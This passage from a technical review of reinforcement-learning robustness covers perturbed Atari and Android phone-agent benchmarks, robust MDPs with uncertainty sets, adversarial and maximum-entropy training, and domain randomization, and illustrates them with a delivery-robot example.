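IMPALA stayed above human level on average across the variations, even though it scored about zero in variations of BankHeist, Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest. The average is an interquartile mean of normalised scores, where 0 is random play and 1 is the level of a professional game tester. An interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results. Four games out of 17 is just under a quarter, so these failures hardly affect the average, though they would matter a great deal to a designer releasing the agent.

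IMPALA did adapt to some changes that other agents did not. In Boxing, it scored 94 whether or not the boxers swapped starting positions, while C51, another deep agent, fell from 77 to −16. When the flying enemies in StarGunner stood still, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000, and DQN's roughly quadrupled. Blüml and colleagues credit IMPALA's better performance to its network design in one place and to its method of collecting data and updating the policy in another, but they do not settle the question.

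The object-based agents also lost less performance, especially when only colours changed. With the red boxer, an agent that received masks marking the objects scored 80, while PPO with ordinary pixels scored −1. SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees over the properties of objects, did best, losing about 20 per cent overall and less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games. Changes to gameplay still caused large drops for most object-based agents.

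Giving an agent objects instead of pixels removes the need to foresee new colours. But someone has to decide in advance which objects and which of their properties matter, and make sure the program still recognises them after a change.

### Phones with pop-ups and lost taps

The Atari agents learned each game from scratch. *AndroidReality* applies a similar test to agents that are built on large pretrained models and operate a phone by looking at screenshots. It uses the 116 tasks from an existing benchmark, AndroidWorld, and inserts a program between the agent and a simulated phone. The program applies one of 24 types of perturbation to each task.

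The perturbation types fall into three classes. State perturbations change how the screen looks, for example by enlarging its text or turning it sideways. Transition perturbations show the agent an unexpected screen, such as an advertisement or a permission request. Action perturbations interfere with the agent's actions, and include delayed taps, frozen apps and a setting that silently drops 8 per cent of actions.

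The study covered eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the largest commercial systems. Six of the models belong to the GUI-Owl family, and their success rates fell by between 13 and 25 percentage points. The best of these on the clean benchmark, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, dropped from 67.7 to 43.1 per cent. The paper's stated range of 13 to 36 points for all eight models is inconsistent with its own results, because UI-TARS-7B-SFT lost between 3 and 13 points in each class and its overall loss must therefore be below 13. The clean scores for the two UI-TARS models appear to come from an earlier paper, so part of the change in their success rates may reflect a different setup.

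*AndroidReality* describes state perturbations as the most damaging and action perturbations as the least, because agents tend to repeat a tap that has no visible effect. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, however, lost about 14 points to state perturbations, 20 to action perturbations and 26 to transition perturbations. Each model attempted each perturbed task only once, and some perturbation types cover very few tasks. Message notifications, for instance, cut the average success of six models from 73 to 13 per cent, but every success rate for this type is a multiple of 20 per cent, which suggests that it covers only five tasks.

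The records of the failed attempts are more informative than the averages. After a change of layout, some agents repeatedly tapped the button's old position, in extreme cases dozens of times. Others did not detect that a tap had failed and carried on with their plan. One agent could record an audio clip on the clean phone, but when a security pop-up appeared, the agent opened the security settings and never returned to the recording. Some agents closed a pop-up correctly and then lost track of what they had been doing.

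The researchers then added a check in which the same model answers four questions before every action: whether it is stuck, whether its last action worked, whether something is in the way, and whether it is still on the task. For GUI-Owl-7B, this reduced failed tasks from 60 to 50 with perturbations and from 44 to 35 without them. The weaknesses were thus present on the clean phone too, but the success rate there did not show what they were. Because the four questions match the four kinds of failure the researchers had just found, a designer cannot tell from this result how well the check would handle a new kind.

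The models may not have been trained in the clean benchmark environment. The drops in score therefore measure how much worse the models perform on a more realistic phone than on the clean benchmark, but do not by themselves show that any model had learned a shortcut.

### When a different training environment works better

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) found exceptions to the assumption that the best place to train an agent for an environment is that environment itself. The paper compares the effect to learning tennis indoors, where a player can master the strokes without wind.

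They built versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout on grids small enough for a program to list every reachable state and compute every transition probability. Then they added noise to the probabilities:

$$T_\delta(s_j\mid s_i,a)=\frac{|S|\,p_{ij}+\delta_{ij}}{|S|+\sum_j\delta_{ij}}$$

Here p_ij is the original probability of moving from state s_i to state s_j after action a, and |S| is the number of states. Each δ_ij is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for low noise or 0.5 for high noise. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a game with 100 states whose δ values cancel out, a draw of 0.5 gives a previously impossible move a probability of 0.005, so a ghost might occasionally jump to a place it could not normally reach. (A negative draw would give such a move a negative probability, which the formula as printed does not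 prevent.)

Bono and colleagues tested agents in the noisy games, comparing those trained with the noise to those trained without it. Both kinds used Q-learning or SARSA, older methods that can store a separate estimate for each action in each state, and trained for 1,000 episodes. The results are averages over 500 agents. Because the program drew new noise before each game, the agents trained with noise had prepared for the right amount of it, but not for the exact probabilities they met in the test.

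On the hardest Pac-Man grid, agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy game than agents trained with it. This held at both noise levels, with both learning methods and both ways of choosing exploratory actions. In Pong and Breakout, the agents trained without noise did as well or better. The experiments covered 60 variants, some of which changed the game in a more recognisable way. For example, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts.

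No policy can score higher in the noisy game than the optimal policy for that game. The agents that trained with noise must therefore have failed to find the optimal policy, and noise-free training has an advantage because agents learn more easily without noise. That advantage might shrink or vanish with more training episodes or a better algorithm.

The advantage of training without noise was also absent in some of the variants. Bono and colleagues explain the difference by what the agents explored during training. They measured the share of all state-action pairs that only one of the two kinds of agent had explored. When that share was small, the agents trained without noise did as well or better in the test. When it was large, the agents trained with noise tended to do better, because they had practised in situations that the others had never met.

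The group averages support this explanation, but the correlations in the paper seem to contradict it. Bono and colleagues define the reward gap as the noise-free agent's reward minus the other agent's, and report that it correlates positively with the difference in exploration (0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong). If their explanation is right, the gap should shrink as that difference grows, so either the sign or the definition is probably a mistake. They leave open whether the effect extends to deep reinforcement learning, although their appendix reports consistent results with DQN on Pac-Man grids.

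A designer needs some knowledge of the noisy environment to use the effect, because the noise-free game doesn't show whether the agent is exploring the right situations. If a delivery robot practises only on a dry bridge, its exploration has the kind of gap that favours training with the change included.

### Which failures more varied training could have prevented

One way to tell a shortcut from other failures is to train the same algorithm on the changed game. If it then does well, the change had not made the game too hard, and the original policy was simply too narrow. Delfosse and colleagues did this with PPO for several games besides Pong, training each agent for 10 million frames:

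| Game and change | Original game | Variation, after training on the original | Variation, after training on the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: only one arm can punch | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the agents seem to have learned a route through one maze rather than how to navigate mazes. Training on several mazes might have prevented this, without the designer needing to know which maze would come next. CoinRun provides more direct evidence. The original experiment trained on 100,000 levels that varied almost everything except the coin's position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment but let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. The resulting agent collected coins anywhere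 in the level, including places where it had never seen one. The designer had to anticipate only that the coin's position might vary, not every position it might take.

In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, however, PPO still scored nothing after training on the simpler versions, although people did much better on those versions than on the originals. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agents never received a reward for reaching the end of the level, so they had nothing to learn from. Adding the simpler versions to the training would not have helped unless the designer also changed the reward or how the agent explored. Longer training might also have worked, since these agents had 10 million frames, a twentieth of what the agents in the larger study had.

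Missing foresight is the better explanation when the change gives the right response a value it never had in training. Nothing in ordinary BankHeist could teach an agent to escape police cars that never stop chasing it. Similarly, agents have no reason to check whether their actions worked if they train on a phone where every tap works or in a sandbox where commands never fail. Better learning from the same experience would not have helped, so the designer had to put these lessons into the training environment or give the agent some way to learn them later. The phone problems would have been easy to anticipate, because anyone who owns a phone has met pop-ups and frozen apps.

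Pong falls between these cases. Training against opponents that move in different ways would probably remove the shortcut, but a designer has little reason to vary the opponent before noticing that its paddle reveals the ball's position. Researchers had been training agents on Pong for about a decade before anyone exposed the problem.

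## Listing possible changes and planning for the worst

To train a phone agent to handle pop-ups or a delivery robot to handle ice, a designer must first describe those changes in a form that a training program can use. She can list particular changes, or she can define a range of environments around the one she expects and look for a policy that does tolerably well in all of them. Both methods require her to guess what might happen, and choosing a range also commits her to a level of caution.

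### What can change, and when

The parts of an MDP can serve as a checklist of possible changes. *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI* (Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2022) applies this checklist to simulated fleets of taxis. It defines the smallest possible perturbations, each of which changes the next-state probabilities for one action in one state, the reward for one action in one state, or the starting state. A blocked road changes the next-state probabilities, because the probability of driving into the next street falls to zero. When a passenger changes her destination, two rewards change, because the reward for dropping her at the old address becomes negative and the reward for dropping her at the new one becomes positive.

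Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, add faults in what the agent receives and does. Their simulated robots have sensors that give noisy readings, freeze at one value, or drop out and send a default, and their actions can be noisy or late. For the delivery robot, the checklist might look like this:

| Part altered | Example |
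|---|---|
| States | A footpath opens that is not on the robot's map |
| Observations | The camera freezes on its last picture |
| Actions | The command to stop takes effect half a second late |
| Transitions | Ice lowers the chance of crossing the bridge |
| Rewards | Customers start to mind noise as well as delay |
| Starting conditions | The robot begins on the far bank instead of at the fork |

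One cause can alter several parts of the Markov decision process at once. Snow, for example, makes the bridge slippery and changes the camera's picture. How a change is classified also depends on how the designer defines the state. Motor wear changes the transition function only if the state doesn't include the wear.

Changes also differ in timing. If a robot's frame is heavier than in the simulation, the difference is constant. A pump's efficiency may drift downward over time. Equipment that wears out, is fully repaired and wears out again follows a cycle. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues imitate this cycle by raising a parameter a little in each episode and resetting it when it reaches a limit. Other changes, such as a road closure, are sudden. Keren and colleagues are mainly interested in such changes, which arrive unexpectedly and at random times.

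The environment is still stationary after a change that stays constant, but if it drifts, cycles or changes suddenly, a policy that works well one month may not work well the next.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also measured what happens when physical parameters change, such as the length of a pole that a cart must balance or the friction under a walking robot's feet. In many cases, a policy trained without such changes failed completely. When they instead varied a parameter between training episodes, wider ranges slowed learning. A designer therefore has reason to be selective about which possibilities to cover.

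### Why no list is complete

Suppose a designer names ten parameters, such as the grip of the bridge, the strength of the wind and the weight of the parcel, and tries each at five levels. That gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing each for one minute would take more than 18 years. Letting each parameter stay constant, drift, cycle or change suddenly would multiply the number of combinations by about a million.

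A fast simulator and a random sample of the combinations would make this more manageable, but they would not help with a parameter nobody listed. If road closures are not among the ten parameters, the road is open in all 9,765,625 combinations, and adding finer levels for the other parameters only produces more combinations in which it is open.

The designer also cannot safely shorten the list by ignoring small changes, because it is hard to know in advance which changes are small. One way to measure the distance between two MDPs is to count the smallest perturbations that turn one into the other. Keren and colleagues point out that this measure can make very different environments look close, since changing a single reward from positive to negative may dramatically alter an agent's behaviour.

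### The best worst case

Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, proposed a way to plan without listing every case. In their robust MDP, published in 2005, an uncertainty set takes the place of the single transition function. The designer decides which transition functions belong to the set, 𝒫, and a robust policy is one whose worst value over the set is as high as possible:

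$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\big[\,R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2R_3+\cdots\,\big]$$

For each policy π, the minimum selects the transition function in the set that is worst for that policy. The maximum then selects the policy whose worst case is best.

At the delivery robot's fork, the dry bridge holds with probability 0.95 and is worth 9, while the road is worth 6. Suppose the designer allows the probability to fall by up to r. In the worst case, the bridge is then worth 20(0.95 − r) − 10, or 9 − 20r. This drops below 6 once r exceeds 0.15, and the robust choice becomes the road. To allow for ice, which lowers the probability to 0.7, the designer needs r = 0.25, so her robot will always take the road.

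Without ice, the robust policy's reward is 3 lower per delivery than that of crossing the bridge. With ice, it is 2 higher, because the road yields 6 and the icy bridge 4. The robust policy therefore does better on average only if the bridge is icy on more than 60 per cent of deliveries. The max-min objective ignores how often each condition occurs. This helps when nobody can estimate those frequencies, but a designer who can may prefer to average over the conditions instead of planning for the worst.

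Now suppose there is no ice but the road closes, and a robot that tries the road has to turn back and gets −2. The robust policy earns −2, while the ordinary policy still earns 9. Preparing for a listed change has made the robot worse off under an unlisted one, because the robust policy avoids the bridge by relying on the road, and the designer listed no possible changes to the road.

### Working out the worst case one step at a time

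For a single choice, a designer can find the worst case by hand. In a longer problem, the usual method works backwards from later states to earlier ones. It needs an assumption called rectangularity, which means that the transition probabilities for each state-action pair can vary independently of all the others. Let 𝒫ₛ,ₐ be the set of next-state probabilities that the designer considers possible after action a in state s. The robust Bellman equation is then:

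$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Q(s, a) is the worst-case value of taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. The program starts with any guess for Q, applies the equation to every state-action pair, and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the correct values. The only difference from ordinary planning is the minimum, which the program can compute separately for each pair.

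Rectangularity also means that the designer doesn't have to predict when the bridge will get worse, only how bad it can get. The equation assumes the worst at every step, so the resulting value is a lower bound however the probabilities change within the set, whether they drift, cycle or jump.

Without rectangularity, the worst case at one bridge may depend on what happens at the others. If a city has 40 bridges and bad weather always weakens 20 of them, there are about 138 billion possible combinations, and a program that considers one bridge at a time cannot tell whether 20 others are already weakened. Some sets of linked changes have a structure that makes them manageable, but no known method handles all such sets efficiently. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) describes rectangularity as a common assumption that keeps the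 problem tractable.

The assumption can make a robot too cautious. Suppose the route has two bridges in a row, and each holds with probability 0.95 when dry. The robot gets a reward of 10 for crossing both and −10 for falling from either. Ice always forms on exactly one bridge and lowers its probability of holding to 0.7. Whichever bridge has the ice, the robot crosses both with probability 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665, so the route's expected reward is 3.3.

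A rectangular set cannot express the constraint that exactly one bridge becomes harder to cross. If it allows the probability of crossing each bridge to fall to 0.7, it also includes the case in which both fall. The robot would then cross both bridges with probability 0.49, and the route would be worth −0.2. If a road around the bridges is worth 2, a planner using the rectangular set will choose the road, while one using the true set will choose the bridges. On icy days, the first planner gives up 1.3 per delivery to guard against a case that the designer knows cannot happen.

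The gap widens with longer routes. With ten bridges and ice on one, the chance of crossing them all is about 0.44, but the rectangular worst case is about 0.03.

Shrinking the set could compensate on one route but not both. If the chance of crossing each bridge can fall only to about 0.815, the chance of crossing two is the correct 0.665. But a robot at the original fork, with one bridge and a road worth 6, would then take the bridge because its worst-case value is 6.3, and on real ice it would earn only 4.

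### Distance and radius

Designers rarely write a range for every probability. More often they start from a nominal transition function, such as the one in the simulator, and include every alternative within a certain distance of it, called the radius. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, study sets that measure distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

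$$\mathcal P_{s,a}=\Big\{P:\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\log\frac{P(s')}{P^0(s')}\le\delta\Big\}$$

P⁰ is the nominal distribution over next states and δ is the radius. The divergence is zero when P and P⁰ are the same and grows as they differ more. On the dry bridge, P⁰ assigns probability 0.95 to crossing and 0.05 to falling. The divergence from P⁰ is about 0.14 for a bridge that holds with probability 0.8, and about 0.32 for the icy bridge. The robust robot therefore switches to the road at a radius of about 0.14, and the designer needs a radius of about 0.32 to include the icy bridge.

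Even for one state and action, such a set contains infinitely many distributions, and Wang and colleagues note that finding the worst member of a general set is usually expensive. For KL sets, a known result reduces the task to a search over a single number, λ:

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\sum_{s'}P^0(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}-\lambda\delta\Big\}$$

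V(s′) is the value of the next state, which is 10 for crossing and −10 for falling. With δ = 0.14, the best λ is about 12.8 and the right-hand side is 6, the same as the road's value.

A radius is convenient because one number covers the whole problem, but the size of the change it allows varies from place to place. A radius of 0.14 lets the probability of crossing fall from 0.95 to 0.80 on this bridge, but only from 0.999 to about 0.95 on a sturdier one. A designer who chooses one radius sets all of these limits at once, probably without checking them.

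Measuring distance by KL divergence also rules out some changes altogether. In the nominal model, taking the road always leads to the destination, so the probability of failure is zero. Any alternative that gives failure a positive probability has an infinite KL divergence, so the set excludes a closed road however large its radius. Herremans and colleagues instead use an optimal transport distance, which measures how far the next state moves, so their set can include outcomes that have zero probability in the nominal model.

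Rewards can have their own uncertainty set. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) put one ball around the transitions and another around the rewards, each with its own radius. They combine both with the kind of tree search used by Go programs, and prove that the estimated value at the root of the tree converges at the same rate as in ordinary tree search.

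A separate allowance for changes in reward does not by itself protect the robot against the closed road. If the designer allows the reward for either route to fall by the same amount, both worst cases fall equally and the robot's choice stays the same. She would have to give the road a larger allowance than the bridge, and she would do that only if she already suspected a problem with the road.

### How much experience a robust policy needs

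These sets let the agent prepare for changed conditions, such as ice, without practising in them. Wang and colleagues assume that the program can draw any number of next states from the nominal simulator, for any state and action. The program estimates P⁰ from these samples, builds the set around the estimate and applies the robust Bellman equation. They ask how many samples it needs to come within a small error ε of the best robust value.

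Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a number of samples proportional to |S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²), ignoring constants and logarithms, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For a radius below 1, Wang and colleagues prove that a robust policy needs at most this many times

$$1+\min\Big\{e^{\delta/p},\ \frac{\sqrt\delta}{p},\ \frac1p\Big\}+\frac{\sqrt\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here p is the smallest non-zero probability in the nominal model. For a problem with p = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and a radius of 0.32, the factor is about 69, compared with 2,000 under the best earlier bound. Both figures leave out constants, so they show how the guarantee grows rather than how many samples a real program would use. The bounds also apply only to problems small enough for a program to sample every state and action, which excludes problems such as controlling a robot with a camera.

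Very small and very large sets require less data. As the radius approaches zero, the amount needed returns to that of ordinary learning. Once the radius reaches log(1/p), about 3.0 in this example, the set includes the case where the rarest possible outcome happens every time. The planner then needs to know only which outcomes can occur, not their accurate probabilities, and an outcome with probability 0.05 occurs about once in 20 tries. But the planner would then choose a policy as if the dry bridge were certain to fail.

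### Three changes chosen by hand

A more direct way to build an uncertainty set is to make a few altered copies of a physics simulator. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) did this for nine simulated control tasks in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, choosing three altered versions of each task for training and three others for testing. In Cartpole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the versions differed in pole length, and the test lengths were 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 metres.

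The agent acted only in an unaltered simulator. After each action, the program worked out what the next state would have been in each of the three altered copies, estimated the value of each, and used the lowest in the learning target:

$$\text{target}=r+\gamma\,\min_{i=1,2,3}Q(s'_i,a'_i)$$

Here r is the reward, s′ᵢ is the next state in copy i, and a′ᵢ is the action the current policy would take there. This is the robust Bellman equation with a three-member set instead of a ball.

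In all nine tasks, the robust agent scored higher on the unseen versions than an agent trained in the usual way. A less cautious variant, which used the average of the three values instead of the lowest, beat the ordinary agent on eight of them but never beat the fully robust agent. To test whether more data explained the difference, Mankowitz and colleagues gave the ordinary agent three times as many episodes on two of the tasks. Its performance on the altered versions did not improve and sometimes got worse.

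On those two tasks, the robust agent was also competitive with the ordinary one in the unaltered simulator, whereas the robust delivery robot earned 3 less reward than the ordinary one on a dry day. The reason may be that one way of moving the cart can balance poles of many lengths, while no single route is best both when the bridge is dry and when it is icy. Robustness greatly reduces reward when the best action depends on conditions that the agent doesn't know when it has to choose.

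The experiments also show that performance depends heavily on the choice of set. In a pendulum swing-up task, the agent originally trained on lengths of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres. Mankowitz and colleagues replaced the longest with 1.3, 1.4 or 2.0 metres and tested the agent on 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. They found that performance improved as the training lengths came closer to the test lengths, and concluded that the robust agent can adapt if its training set roughly captures the dynamics of the test environments.

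They remark that it was common to pick both the uncertainty set and the test environments by hand, and they defend this because practitioners often know a lot about their field. That is a fair defence of hand-picking the uncertainty set used in training, since someone who builds pendulums knows which lengths are likely. But in these examples the same people chose both sets and varied the same parameter in each. The results are therefore good evidence that the method extends to new lengths near the expected ones, but they don't show how it would handle a different kind of change, such as a loose joint.

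### Training against an opponent

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, consider it infeasible to list every parameter that might differ between a simulator and the world. They instead use the idea from control theory that many modelling errors act like extra forces. If the ground has more friction than the simulator assumed, a walking robot experiences something like a push against its feet. A robot that can withstand well-chosen pushes might therefore cope with changes in friction or mass that nobody listed in advance.

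One way to find pushes that disrupt an agent is to train a second agent, the adversary, whose reward is the negative of the first agent's. The program trains the first agent against a fixed adversary, then trains the adversary against the fixed first agent, and repeats. As the first agent learns to resist one kind of push, the adversary earns more reward by finding another.

Pinto and colleagues tested this on five simulated machines, training 50 policies for each from different random starts. On four of the five, the adversarially trained policies scored higher on average than ordinary ones, even when nothing disturbed them. The fifth task, balancing a pendulum, was easy for both. They also report that the adversarially trained policies generalised better to changes in mass and friction, which the adversary had never altered directly. The designer did not have to specify a range for either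 in advance.

The designer still chooses where the adversary can apply force. In Pinto and colleagues' experiments, it could push a one-legged hopper only on its foot, a two-legged walker on both feet, and a simplified cheetah on its torso and feet. They recommend using knowledge of the task in this way to target a machine's weak points. The designer also sets the maximum force, which limits the disturbances as a radius would. If the maximum is zero, the method reduces to ordinary training. Too much force makes learning unstable, and an unreasonably strong adversary can prevent the agent from ever succeeding.

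Forces can imitate only some of the changes on the checklist. A push on the foot does not resemble a frozen camera, a late command or a change in what customers want. Pinto and colleagues suggest that an adversary in a simulator could have other powers, such as suddenly changing the friction or mass, but then somebody again has to list the parameters that can change.

### Protection from randomness

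Another method does without both the list and the opponent. Maximum-entropy training, which many standard algorithms use to encourage exploration, pays the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. Entropy is 0 for a robot that always takes the same route and about 0.69 for one that tosses a fair coin between two. The algorithm maximises the average reward plus the entropy times a number T, called the temperature. At the fork, the best policy under this rule takes the bridge with probability

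$$\frac{e^{9/T}}{e^{9/T}+e^{6/T}}$$

With T = 3, this is 0.73, and the robot takes the road the rest of the time. Its average reward under three conditions compares with the other policies as follows:

| Condition | Always the bridge | Always the road | Bridge 73% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry bridge, open road | 9 | 6 | 8.2 |
| Icy bridge, open road | 4 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Dry bridge, closed road | 9 | −2 | 6.0 |

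The random policy is neither the best nor the worst of the three in any row. It gives some protection against the closed road, which the designer of the robust robot left off the list of possible changes.

In 2021 Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine proved that maximum-entropy training already solves a class of robust problems, though the uncertainty set is implicit. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) explains that this training favours random policies that do well under a range of changes in dynamics.

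For a single choice, the set is easy to work out. Let b be the average pay for the bridge and d the pay for the road. With T = 3, the random policy has the highest worst-case pay over all the combinations that satisfy

$$\tfrac12\Big(e^{(9-b)/3}+e^{(6-d)/3}\Big)=1$$

The usual rewards, 9 and 6, satisfy this equation, as does a reward of 7.86 on both routes, which is the worst case for the random policy. Throughout the set, a loss on one route comes with a gain on the other, so the icy bridge (4 and 6) and the closed road (9 and −2) are outside it. The policy reduced the effect of both changes in the table, but its worst-case guarantee doesn't apply to them.

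The designer no longer chooses the set of possible changes directly, but determines it through the temperature T and the scale of the rewards. If she multiplied every reward by ten and left T at 3, the robot would take the bridge almost every time. She also has to keep the robot's choices random after release, because if it always takes its more probable route, it will always cross the bridge, as before.

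Schott and colleagues consider methods of this kind suitable for smooth uncertainty, but not usually for specific attacks. The results of Mankowitz and colleagues are another reason not to rely on a bonus for randomness alone. In their main experiments, the ordinary agent did worse than the robust agent in all nine tasks, even though its objective included a related term that penalised large departures from its previous policy. The comparison is indirect, however, because penalising policy changes is not the same as rewarding randomness.

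### Choosing the set later, or by its effect

Most of these methods require the designer to choose the set of possible changes before training and to retrain the agent if she revises it. Herremans and colleagues instead add robustness after training, to an agent that has learned both a policy and a model of its environment's transitions. Before each action, the agent uses the model to predict several steps ahead. At each step, it shifts the predicted state, within a fixed radius, in the direction that most lowers its estimated value. The agent then takes the action that does best under these pessimistic predictions.

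The method was tested on a simulated hopper with a changed torso mass or friction, and on a robot arm with changed damping or gearing. In all cases, performance fell less than it did for the same agent without pessimistic planning. A designer could use the method to make a robot more cautious when ice is forecast, without retraining it.

The learned model is reliable only near the experience it was trained on, and the pessimistic shifts can take its predictions outside that range. Herremans and colleagues therefore train several models and stop looking ahead when the models' predictions differ too much. On the robot arm, the method did worse than the unmodified agent without this precaution. The method also has no formal guarantee beyond a single step, because the program lowers the ordinary estimate of value and has no worst-case estimate.

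Choosing the radius still takes judgement. Herremans and colleagues raised it from 0.01 until performance in the unaltered environment collapsed, made the stopping rule stricter to restore performance, and repeated this until robustness stopped improving. They settled on 0.06 for the hopper and 0.3 for the arm. For the hopper, values from 0.045 to 0.075 worked well and 0.12 was too large. Measuring robustness presumably requires some altered environments, so a designer who postpones choosing the radius still has to think of changes to tune it on.

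Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, study errors in observations and replace the radius with the amount of reward a designer is willing to lose, which she may find easier to judge. They show that the usual set is crude because it lets every reading be wrong by up to the same amount in every state. They added a constant error of 0.4 to one reading at a time on a simulated hopper that normally scored about 3,548. The score did not fall when the error was in the torso's angle, but it dropped to 415 when the error was in the speed at which the torso rotates.

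Their method gives each reading its own limit and recalculates the limits at every state the agent visits. It makes them as large as it can while keeping the estimated worst loss below a tolerance that the designer sets. The less a reading affects the policy, the wider its limit. The method derives the limits from the policy and an estimate of how much better or worse each action is than the average, so the designer does not have to know which readings matter.

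The calculation involves several approximations, and losses sometimes exceed the tolerance. Chen and colleagues tried four tolerances on four training algorithms and three simulated machines, and attacked each policy in four ways. The largest loss they found was within the tolerance in 77 per cent of these 48 settings, and no more than a quarter above it in 85 per cent. Some losses were about three times the tolerance. Still, the tolerance predicted the damage better than a uniform limit did. On the simulated cheetah, a uniform limit of 0.2 reduced one policy's discounted reward by 399 points and another's by only 12, while a tolerance of 40 led to losses of 34 and 22.

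So far, Chen and colleagues have used the sets only to evaluate finished policies, not for training, and they warn that the estimates may be unreliable early in learning. The designer also has to adjust one more setting for each machine and algorithm.

The tolerance also applies to discounted reward, so a policy can stay within it despite losing reward late in an episode. At a tolerance of 40, the largest discounted loss for one hopper policy was 31, but under one attack at that tolerance, its total undiscounted reward for an episode fell from 3,203 to 1,198.

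## Training across a range of environments

A robust policy is optimized for the worst environment in a set, however rarely that environment occurs. A designer who finds this too cautious can instead train for good average performance over many environments. In this method, called domain randomization, the training program draws random values for simulator parameters such as friction, mass or the delay before a motor responds, usually at the start of each episode. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely adopted way of moving a policy from a simulator to a real robot.

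### Averaging over a chosen distribution

Write λ for the simulator's parameters and μ for the distribution from which the program draws them. Domain randomization looks for the policy with the highest average value:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\lambda\sim\mu}\big[V_\pi(\lambda)\big]$$

V_π(λ) is the value of policy π in the simulator with parameters λ. This objective averages that value over the settings, whereas the robust objective takes the minimum. When μ gives every setting the same probability, *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) identifies the objective with Laplace's principle of insufficient reason. Under this principle, cases should be treated as equally likely when there are no grounds for thinking one more likely than another.

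Suppose the designer of the delivery robot doesn't know how well the bridge will hold, so her program draws p evenly from 0.7 to 1. The average p is 0.85, so the bridge is worth 20 × 0.85 − 10, or 7. The road is worth 6, so the robot learns to take the bridge. If she is a little more worried and draws p from 0.5 to 1, the average is 0.75, the bridge is worth 5, and the robot learns to take the road. The real bridge is the same in both cases, but the robot's route depends on whether she sets the lower limit above or below 0.6.

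The shape of the distribution also matters. If she kept the wide range but drew half the values from between 0.9 and 1 and the rest evenly from below 0.9, the average p would be 0.825, the bridge would be worth 6.5, and the robot would take it again.

Including a condition in training does not guarantee good behaviour in it. The icy bridge, with p = 0.7, is at the edge of the narrower range, but the robot trained on that range still crosses it and averages 4 instead of 6. The robot learned correctly, but it cannot tell the conditions apart, so it has to choose one route for all of them. It could do better with a memory of earlier crossings, or with a camera if the simulator turned the bridge white whenever p was low.

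Averaging across environments is a particular problem when a policy must respect a safety limit. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example in which a policy exceeds the limit in the real environment even though the simulators it was trained on are arbitrarily close to reality. The most rewarding action is the best choice under every training distribution, so randomization never leads the agent to the only action that is safe in reality.

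Still, a range of simulators can be far better than one. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a network to estimate a cube's orientation from simulated camera images. Without randomization, its average error was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. With randomized lighting, colours, camera positions and other features of the images, the error was 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real images.

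### Ranges that widen during training

Akkaya and colleagues worked at OpenAI, which in 2018 had trained a robot hand to turn a block to requested orientations. The training used ranges that the researchers had tuned by hand over several months. For the Rubik's cube, they developed automatic domain randomization, in which the program sets the ranges itself:

1. It starts with one simulator, calibrated to measurements of the real hand, so that each parameter's upper and lower limits are the same.
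2. It picks a parameter and one of its two limits at random, fixes the parameter at that limit, and draws all the others from their current ranges.
3. It runs the policy and counts the successes. In the block task, a success is reaching a requested orientation, and the episode ends after 50 successes, a drop or a timeout.
4. Once it has 240 results for the same limit, it averages them. If the average is at least 20, it moves the limit outward by 0.02, and if the average is 10 or less, it moves the limit inward by 0.02. It then discards the results and starts collecting again.

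The policy learns from these tests, which make up about half of all episodes. It also learns from the other episodes, in which the program draws every parameter from its current range.

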